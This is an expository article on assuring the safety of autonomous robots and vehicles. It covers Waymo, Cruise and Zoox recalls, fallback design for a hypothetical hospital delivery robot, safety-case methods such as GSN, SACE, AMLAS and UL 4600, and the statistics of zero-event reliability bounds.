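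### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a more detailed public record of what happens at the edge of a domain because it files recall reports with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Such a recall is a notice that the company intends to fix a software fault, and the cars don't necessarily leave the road, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* explains.

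On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood then swept it away. Waymo described the defect, which affected 3,791 vehicles, as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

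So detection had worked, but the response was wrong. Waymo did not say why it designed the response that way, but the base-rate problem may explain it. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops for every puddle on a 40 mph road risks being hit from behind.

The interim remedy did not change that choice. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow what it calls the approved scope of operation, which serves much the same purpose as an ODD. The narrower scope excluded more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

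The narrower scope probably didn't keep the cars out of floodwater entirely. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those may have been slower streets that the interim remedy didn't cover.

### The freeway recalls and California's ban

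Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. On 11 and 19 April, the same month as the flood, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

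On 18 May, seven more cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger on one ride in May told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo says the May entries happened because the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles and addressed both causes. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to a car that had entered one.

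The company started installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* describes a gradual return in late July. These dates are compatible if Waymo began with a few cars in June and gave most passengers access only weeks later.

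The entries then resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents showing that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101. The next day, another car tried to pass two California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

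Waymo updated the approved scope on 6 November to reduce the risk of its cars entering closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones, according to Shepardson in *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November by adding a restriction to the company's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV judged the cars an imminent hazard to public safety and will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

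On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy when Rivers reported on the recall on 30 November.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The filings list at least 24 entries into closed lanes over the year, but not how many closed lanes Waymo's cars handled correctly, so they can't be used to tell whether the June software reduced the rate of entries. Any reduction was too small for Waymo or the DMV to keep the freeways open to its cars.

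### Which part of the loop failed

The incidents involve three different failures that need different fixes. The Phoenix failure was one of detection, because the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. Better perception would help, and so would outside information, because the road authorities had planned the closures in advance.

In San Antonio the car detected possible deep water but responded wrongly, because its rule for that condition was to slow down. Better cameras would not have helped. The same failure appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early. The May entries into construction zones in the Bay Area may have involved both a failure to detect the zone and a wrong response.

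A Waymo collision from November is harder to classify. The car followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something hid the officer from view before the collision. The car had already detected the officer, so the failure was probably one of memory. A monitor that uses only current observations will treat a condition as over once it is out of sight, even if it continues. Waymo filed a separate recall for this problem and completed the software update on 6 November.

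The remaining failure is a permitted scope that includes conditions the system cannot handle. Waymo's freeway scope included roads where lanes closed for construction, and its cars could not reliably keep out of the closed lanes. Cars entered closed lanes again on 9 November, after Waymo had narrowed the scope, which shows how hard it is to narrow a scope precisely. Either the new scope still included roads with closed lanes, or Waymo's controls did not keep the cars off the excluded roads.

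A narrower scope can compensate for poor perception or bad choices only if the operator can identify the excluded condition by some other means. A weather forecast can indicate where a road may flood, and a construction schedule can list planned closures, but neither predicts that police will slow traffic on a given evening. Excluding all freeways is cruder but works much better, because a car can check on its map whether a road is a freeway. Waymo therefore replaced a condition that its cars had to infer with one they could check directly, which meant giving up every freeway trip.

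Freeways are so unforgiving partly because of speed. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 77 metres from 100 km/h. Clubic points out that remote help is also harder to use at speed, because a reply takes time. At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 280 metres during a ten-second wait.

Clubic also reports that Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo has had trouble with details such as the gap between two cones since it moved to end-to-end learning. In this approach, the system learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. His view fits the May entries, where cars drove between cones. But Koopman is an outsider, and Waymo's recall reports don't attribute the defect to any particular way of training the software.

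### When stopping does the harm

All of this assumes that a stopped machine is safe, which is often false. The best-known counterexample is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

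California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a crash. The car was already in the best state available when it first stopped, and pulling over made things worse. Pulling over is the standard example of a good fallback because it clears the lane and protects the passengers, but after a collision a machine should stay where it is until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or touching it. This rule will sometimes block a road unnecessarily, which is a much smaller harm than injuring someone.

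Stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that balances. Engineers of industrial machines distinguish three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power left on. Cutting the power immediately suits a conveyor belt, but it makes a humanoid fall over. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, while a wheeled robot of the same mass moving at 1.0 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy.

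A humanoid can instead crouch, sit or lower itself to the floor before the power goes off. Each of these takes time, floor space, and working motors and balance sensors, but the robot may be stopping because those parts have failed. ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that stay upright through active control. It was still an early draft in 2025, so it could not yet serve as a published benchmark for how a humanoid should stop. Because its scope is industrial, a humanoid on a hospital ward would need a further safety argument even after the standard is published.

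The hospital robot stands on wheels and can't fall over in this way, but its arm raises a similar problem. If the gripper opens when it loses power, a 5-kilogram container may land on somebody's foot. If it stays shut, it keeps hold of any sleeve or finger caught in it. The developer could fit a gripper that holds its load without power and has a manual release, and teach the staff where the release is.

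The right fallback therefore depends on what the robot is doing when the problem arises. A developer might start with a list like this one.

| Situation | Harm from stopping at once | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The fire alarm sounds in a corridor | The robot obstructs the evacuation | Drive slowly to the nearest marked recess and stop there |
| The arm is inside a cupboard when the light fails | The arm blocks the corridor | Keep hold of the container, withdraw the arm slowly, then stop |
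| The main camera fails in a lift | Nobody else can use the lift | Stop, call staff, and let them release the brakes and push the robot out |
| The robot touches a person | Continued pressure if the arm stays rigid | Stop the wheels, let the arm go slack without dropping its load, and call staff |

The first two fallbacks require the robot to keep moving after it has left its ODD. A sounding fire alarm is an excluded condition, yet the robot must drive to the recess while the alarm sounds and people hurry past. The developer has to test that drive under those conditions, with every robot in the building looking for a recess at the same time. The robot also needs a simpler fallback in case the drive fails, such as stopping close to the wall with brakes that hold without power and that any nurse can release by hand.

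## How the safety argument is built and challenged

The developer of the hospital robot now has an ODD, a monitor for the ODD's limits and a list of fallbacks. The developer must still persuade other people that a robot built this way is acceptably safe, and must present the argument so that they can find its weak points.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches anybody who steps into its path". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that links what we know or assume to the claim.

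Safety case writers can easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for AI models that uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without reasoning to connect the two. A robot maker would make the same mistake by writing "the robot is safe around people" above a report of 3,000 successful tests. Readers couldn't tell why those tests support the claim, or whether the people in them resembled patients.

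Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s, sets out the reasoning as a diagram. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim the developer has to support. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals together support the larger one. Rounded boxes give the context needed to interpret a goal, such as the ODD. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the developer relies on without supporting it in the diagram. The circles at the bottom hold references to evidence, which GSN calls solutions.

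### One branch for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital and the developer agree that the fleet may knock over at most one person a year. The fleet makes a million trips a year, and on 2% of them, or 20,000, somebody steps into a robot's path at least a metre ahead of it, which leaves the robot room to stop if it detects them. If the software fails to detect 0.1% of these people and the robot hits everyone it fails to detect, there are 20 collisions a year. If one collision in 20 causes a fall, the fleet knocks over one person a year and just meets the limit.

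The safety argument rests on a test in which people stepped out 3,000 times and the robot detected them every time. If the true miss rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 independent trials would be at most 5%.

The table lists the branch from top to bottom. The last column gives a defeater for each entry, which is a reason that would make that step fail if it were true.

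| Element | Content | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The fleet is acceptably safe while delivering within its ODD | Several small risks add up to a large one |
| Context | The ODD tables and an agreed limit for each kind of injury | The limits leave out harm from late deliveries |
| Strategy 1 | Show that each listed hazard stays within its limit | Two hazards are worse together, as with braking and hot soup |
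| Assumption 1 | The list contains every serious hazard | Nobody listed the infusion line |
| Goal 2 | The robots knock over at most one person a year | People also fall while dodging a robot that never touches them |
| Strategy 2 | Multiply step-outs by the miss rate and by the share of collisions that cause a fall | The people whom the software misses are also the likeliest to fall |
| Assumption 2 | One collision in 20 causes a fall | Frail patients fall far more often |
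| Goal 3 | The software misses at most 0.1% of people who step out | It misses more of them at 50 lux, which the ODD permits |
| Solution 1 | Report of 3,000 staged step-outs with no misses | The tests came before the latest software update |

Assumption 2 is probably the weakest entry. Suppose a third of the people who step out are frail patients, and one in five of those hit by a robot falls over. The 20 collisions then cause about two falls a year, double the limit. The test report is still accurate and Goal 3 holds, but Goal 2 is false. More staged step-outs would not reveal the problem, because they test detection and the error is in the assumption about what happens after a collision.

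The software update removes the reason for believing Goal 3 without showing that the goal is false, because the report describes the robot as it was before the update. A developer that looks only for evidence against its claims could overlook this kind of defeater, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS ask for

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon led the drafting. Much of the standard lists topics and pitfalls that the safety case has to address, which can help developers structure the argument and look for defeaters. It doesn't require a particular notation or set a numerical threshold for safety.

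York's SACE guidance provides more of the argument itself. Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then split it into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. They support the first claim by arguing that a specification of safe behaviour, called the safe operating concept, deals with every hazardous scenario. The second claim covers situations such as a robot ending up on a wet floor or having to drive to a recess during a fire alarm.

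SACE also uses GSN's assurance claim points, drawn as small black squares on the diagram. Each marks a place where the developer must give a separate argument for confidence in something, such as the completeness of the hazard list. In the hospital's branch, Assumption 1 would get a black square, and the developer would explain in the separate argument who looked for hazards and how.

AMLAS is York's method for one part of the system, the machine-learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and integration into the whole system. In the hospital's branch it would apply to Goal 3. The developer would have to justify the 0.1% miss rate as a requirement, show that the data include people with walking frames in dim corridors, and verify the trained detector on data its trainers had not used. The developer would then have to check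 that the detector still performs on the robot's own cameras and computer.

SACE, AMLAS and UL 4600 fit together fairly well. A hospital developer could take its overall structure from SACE, build the argument for the detector with AMLAS, and go through UL 4600's lists to find what both had missed. It would still need an additional argument for 100 robots looking for recesses at once, because SACE covers individual systems and does not address fleets that work together. It would also have to get a definition of "sufficiently safe" from somewhere else, because SACE takes that definition as an input.

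### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, publishes the upper part of its safety argument. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five subclaims support it, including that the vehicles are acceptably safe when parts fail and when people misuse them in foreseeable ways.

These claims branch into subclaims, and Aurora's safety case for trucks that customers own and run without anyone behind the wheel contains about 550 claims in total. Aurora assigns each one to a team that must produce the evidence. One claim is that the company measures safety performance indicators to monitor safety. Aurora lists test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments as possible kinds of evidence, but the public framework doesn't include the evidence itself. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* reports that the company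 has completed safety cases for several driverless releases, but outsiders have to take this on trust.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its safety case but doesn't present the case itself. Waymo uses tables in ordinary language instead of GSN diagrams. For each acceptance criterion, it has to argue that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Arguing the two points separately is useful because a car can pass a poorly chosen test.

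In a safety post of 24 September 2026, Waymo pointed readers to its criteria for releasing the system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria. One compares the predicted collision rate at each level of severity with an adjusted human benchmark. Another tests the software in conflicts that other road users cause and compares its performance with a reference, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Waymo also sets targets for improper stops and stranded cars, and reviews how the system behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Several criteria concern the company's processes, such as whether it resolves known risks on time.

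The owner of each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to a safety board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as leaving denser fog out of the ODD, capping the fleet's total mileage, installing the software on a few cars first, or allowing more miles in one city than in another. The hospital could similarly allow 10 robots on two wards before allowing 100 everywhere.

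The company combines all twelve criteria by judgement, and none formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases in the past. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats this analysis before major software updates and before moving into new areas. By that account, Waymo did a similar review of freeway driving before opening it to the public. Waymo may have predicted the overall crash risk correctly, but the review didn't prevent the closed-lane incidents that led California to bar the cars from its freeways.

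### Zoox's single number

According to its own account, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox combines its risks into a single estimate of how many miles its cars will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate covers the driving software, vehicle faults, and mistakes by the remote staff who advise the cars. It has to meet a target based on human crash data for similar roads before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations.

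Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company couldn't put a safety driver in it and accumulate millions of supervised miles. It relied more on simulation and analysis, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports, and later compared its predictions with the fleet's record over about 3 million miles. Zoox's Qi Hommes, who leads the work, told Axios she believes no other company adds up all its risks in this way.

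Favarò and colleagues at Waymo would doubt that the sum is meaningful, because they hold that nobody can yet calculate a complete total for such different sources of harm. The disagreement also matters for the hospital, because its branch has the defeater "several small risks add up to a large one", which only some kind of sum can answer. A sum also makes it harder to excuse one bad result by pointing to eleven good ones.

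However, a hazard that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, and a very rare one adds almost nothing. Zoox accepts that very rare hazards barely affect the total and keeps a separate set of rare collision-avoidance tests, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 of Zoox's driverless robotaxis, because their software might not detect heavy smoke. One had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026).

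The faulty software had been on the road since 23 April, and Zoox filed the recall on 8 July, about five weeks before it published the framework. If the company was already using this process in April, the software passed with the fault in it. Outsiders can't tell whether Zoox left smoke out of its calculation or included it and judged the risk acceptable. Those would be failures of different steps and would need different corrections.

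| Developer | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Main claims and the kinds of evidence that could support them | The evidence for each claim |
| Waymo | Method, twelve release criteria and approval process | The completed safety case and the numerical targets for a release |
| Zoox | Method and the data behind its human benchmark | How much safer than humans a release must be, and the fleet's current estimate |

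Companies can legitimately keep some evidence private, such as details that would help an attacker. The reasons for withholding the thresholds are weaker. Favarò and colleagues leave out targets because industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. That is a good reason not to impose Waymo's numbers on everyone else, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish the numbers it already uses.

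### Three ways to define "acceptably safe"

Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. A comparison with the human average is easy to explain, and crash records can eventually show whether the company has met its target. The comparison needs a good human benchmark, though, and the hospital would struggle to find one. National databases record road crashes, but a hospital is unlikely to know how many times its porters bump into people per 1,000 deliveries.

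Waymo aims for the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition lets a developer consider more than the crash rate. For example, a robot that never touched anybody but regularly blocked a resuscitation team could still pose an unreasonable risk. But there is no agreed way to turn these moral concepts into a threshold, so in practice the company's own safety board decides what counts as reasonable.

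British safety practice requires an operator to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than preventing the harm is worth. Suppose a hospital can fit soft bumpers to its 100 robots for £30,000. The bumpers last five years and prevent one fall every two years. If the hospital values preventing a fall at £40,000, the bumpers are worth £100,000, and it should fit them even if the robots already knock over fewer people than porters do. It wouldn't have to spend £3 million on ceiling sensors to prevent one more fall.

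The human comparison is too weak by itself because it would let the developer stop before fitting the bumpers. Under the cost test alone, a dangerous robot could pass if every improvement were expensive. British practice therefore also includes a level of risk that is intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce. A sensible criterion for the hospital would combine a firm upper limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit.

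### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman argues in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a good average can hide a transfer of risk to particular groups. Suppose deliveries by hospital porters injure ten people a year, eight staff and two patients. Robots take over and injure six, one staff member and five patients. Total injuries have fallen by 40%, but injuries to patients have risen from two to five. The patients, whom the hospital exists to protect, didn't agree to take on this extra risk.

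A defender of averages can answer that four fewer people are hurt each year, and that keeping the porters would mean choosing those four injuries. For road vehicles, they can add that most people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians, so nearly everyone may gain over a lifetime from fewer injuries overall. This argument is weaker in a hospital, where a frail patient benefits little from fewer injuries to staff. It is also incomplete on the road, because some people never drive.

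The more practical reply is to check each group separately. Waymo does this before release with a criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. By its own count through June 2026, Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than its human benchmark, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. If the figures are right, they are strong evidence against a transfer of risk to any of those three groups. They don't rule out a transfer to smaller groups within those three, such as wheelchair users or children.

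Checking more groups leaves fewer events in each. If the hospital's count of injured patients rises from two to five in a year, the increase could be due to chance. The hospital can't wait for enough injuries to find out, so the developer should test the system with stand-ins for the likely victims, such as volunteers who use walking frames and dummies that fall as easily as a frail patient.

Favarò and colleagues reject the choice between average outcomes and behaviour in single events because a developer needs both. Their position is sensible, but they concede most of Koopman's objection by taking it. A company that accepts that a good average can't excuse bad behaviour towards a particular person also needs a rule for when that behaviour should stop a release, and Waymo hasn't published one.

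### Do authors overlook contrary evidence?

The main criticism of safety cases is that the author begins with the conclusion. Someone whose job is to show that a robot is safe will tend to collect supporting evidence and explain away whatever doesn't fit, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Favarò and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that GSN's tree-like structure can encourage this bias, and accept that Waymo's tables may have the same weakness.

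The strongest evidence for the criticism comes from the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of an RAF aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan. BAE Systems had done most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case a few years before the loss, and when it presented that work as complete in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe after the type had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

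The open hazards were in the company's own files, but people who expected a reassuring answer didn't pursue them. A robot developer could make the same mistake after an uneventful three-month trial, especially if it had already announced a launch date.

We can't tell from the Nimrod how common this failure is, because the inquiry took place only after an aircraft was lost. Safety cases for aircraft that never crashed may be just as biased, or much better. The Nimrod was also an old design when BAE wrote its safety case, so the argument could have little effect on how engineers built the aircraft. A robot developer can write the argument during design and change the robot when a step in the argument fails.

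Some critics would do without the safety case. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who thinks that safety cases for advanced AI have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case already does this. That describes good practice, but the Nimrod shows how far actual practice can fall short. And if developers only collect evidence, without making an argument, nobody has to write down that one collision in 20 causes a fall, so nobody is likely to question it.

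Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but rename it the "risk case" to focus attention on danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have changed little unless someone was also given the job of looking for reasons to reject the case.

### Writing down defeaters and confidence

One remedy is to make the author record objections. Waymo's tables have a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the author has to describe alternatives and explain why the company rejected them. GSN's current standard also lets authors draw a challenge to a goal in the diagram. Recording objections makes doubts harder to ignore, but an author can fill Waymo's column with weak ones. The column also has no obvious place for an objection that the company hasn't yet answered, because each entry has to include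 the reasons for rejecting the alternative.

A better record would give each defeater a status, an owner and a test. For example, "frail patients fall more often" would stay open until the developer had measured how hard the robot pushes and how much force it takes to make a frail person fall. The safety board would see the number of open defeaters beside the favourable results. Incidents should also add defeaters to the record. After a recall for undetected smoke, every developer of similar machines could ask which step of its own argument covers smoke.

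Another remedy is to state how confident the developer is in each step, because a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If the developer is 90% sure of each of five steps, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 59% sure that all five hold. But engineers rarely have data behind a figure like 90%, so the combined figure is usually a guess too. In a real argument the doubts are also likely to overlap, since the same poor hazard analysis may weaken several steps.

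Rough confidence levels are still useful for deciding what to do next. In the hospital's branch, the developer might have high confidence in the detection tests but low confidence in its estimate of the share of collisions that cause a fall. It should then spend the next month studying falls rather than running another 3,000 step-outs, which would be easier but would add evidence to a step that is already well supported.

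### Who checks the argument

Neither remedy works well if the same people propose the claims and decide which objections count. Waymo therefore has a team led by safety experts write the safety case, separately from the people who run the methods it describes. The owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so the arrangement protects better against engineers' attachment to their methods than against company pressure to launch.

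External assessment addresses part of that problem. Waymo (2025) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD examined its safety-case programme over several months, reading policies and interviewing staff. TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme followed an industry best-practice document and met an international standard for assurance cases. The audit covered how Waymo creates claims, gathers evidence and manages the process. This is worthwhile, but it does not establish that the cars are safe, because a company can follow a sound process and still accept a wrong assumption.

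Independent assessment also fails if the assessor doesn't do the work. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, had failed to read BAE's reports properly before it supported signing off the work. The hospital should therefore ask what an assessor will examine and who can stop the launch if the assessor objects. The assessor would need the raw test recordings, the list of open defeaters and enough time in the corridors to notice an infusion line.

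The hospital can also check the assessor. With the developer's help, it could plant five errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a test report for an old software version or a hazard with no evidence that it is controlled. An assessor who finds only two has probably missed real errors too. Finding all five would be weaker evidence of a thorough review, because planted errors are likely to be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of.

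## How much operation a reliability claim needs

The developer's 3,000 staged step-outs with no misses supported a miss rate of at most 0.1% (3 divided by 3,000). The same arithmetic works for hours in service, and it shows that a hospital learns rather little from a year in which its robots seriously injure nobody.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose serious injuries occur at random, at a steady rate of λ per robot-hour. In T hours the fleet will cause λT of them on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of such events, puts the chance of none at all at e^(−λT). When λT is 3, that chance is about 5%. A fleet whose true rate is 3/T or more would therefore get through T hours without an injury at most one time in 20, and statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper limit on the rate. (The 3 is a rounding of 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.)

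The limit means that robots with an injury rate above 3/T would probably have hurt somebody by now. The probability that the rate is below 3/T isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe about the robots' safety before the first delivery.

The hospital fleet operates for 200,000 hours a year, so a first year without a serious injury leaves an upper limit of 1.5 serious injuries per 100,000 hours. The hospital still couldn't rule out a rate just below that limit, which would mean nearly three serious injuries a year.

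Suppose the developer instead aims for one serious injury in 10 million hours. A single hospital would then have one every 50 years on average, but 500 hospitals with such fleets would still have ten a year in total. Supporting the target with a record free of serious injuries would take 30 million hours, or 150 years of operation by one hospital's fleet.

Even that understates the difficulty, because robots that only just meet the target have a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours without an injury. Robots ten times safer than the target would have about a 74% chance. If one injury occurs, the required exposure rises to about 47 million hours.

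### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the injury rate is constant, injuries are independent of each other, staff report every injury, and operating conditions stay the same. All four assumptions could easily fail in a hospital's first year with the system.

Software updates may invalidate the assumption that the failure rate is constant. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tested software is the same version the claim covers. If the developer updates the robots every quarter, each version runs for only 50,000 hours, and a quarter without failures supports an upper limit of 6 failures per 100,000 hours. A developer who wants to add in the older hours must also argue that the update made nothing worse.

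If staff report only half of the serious injuries, a year with no reports leaves an upper limit of 3 serious injuries in 100,000 hours instead of 1.5. The hospital may not know what share goes unreported, particularly when a patient falls at night and nobody connects the fall with a robot that has since driven away.

A change in operating conditions can weaken a reliability claim even more. Suppose the robots spend 1% of their hours, or 2,000 hours, in the emergency department without an injury. The upper limit on the injury rate there is then 1.5 in 1,000 hours, 100 times higher than the limit for the whole fleet. If the hospital later sends most of its robots to that department, the fleet's low average injury rate will be a poor guide to what happens.

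### RAND's millions and billions of miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

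In 2016 no known fleet had 100 such cars. The 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall could cover the distance in a little over three months at the same unrealistic pace. Covering the distance is therefore now feasible, but the cars do it while carrying passengers. RAND's main point was that developers couldn't supply this evidence before release by driving alone.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. Over 5 billion miles, drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are truly 20% safer about 43. Chance makes a count of 43 vary by roughly its square root, 6.6. A 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths, which is the difference here. Over a shorter distance, the gap shrinks faster than the variation, so chance could easily explain the difference.

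Cars that really are 20% safer would still fail the test half the time at 5 billion miles. They would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing, and cars that are only 5% safer would need 215 billion.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
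| 20% better, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all reached their estimates of billions of miles with a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which need no such approximation. It matters little at 43 deaths, but a great deal when the cars are much safer than people. RAND's formula implies that about 177 million miles would be enough to show that cars 80% safer than people are better. That is too few, because even cars that never kill anyone need 275 million miles to show that they are no worse. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

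Billions of miles are needed only to show modest improvements, and a company whose cars are much safer than human drivers can show this far sooner. Kalra and Paddock treated human crash and death rates as exactly known, which made their figures too low. The death rate changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), and the true number of crashes may be about twice the number that drivers report.

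### The limit described in 1993

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants reached similar conclusions long before driverless cars. Two papers from 1993 are still the standard references. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, so the hospital's target is right at the threshold.

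A flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing each fault as testing reveals it and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell steeply over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

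Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause failures most often also show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and engineers gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time afterwards.

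Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the program receives one input a second, each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the voted system fails about once in 90 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's plausible explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

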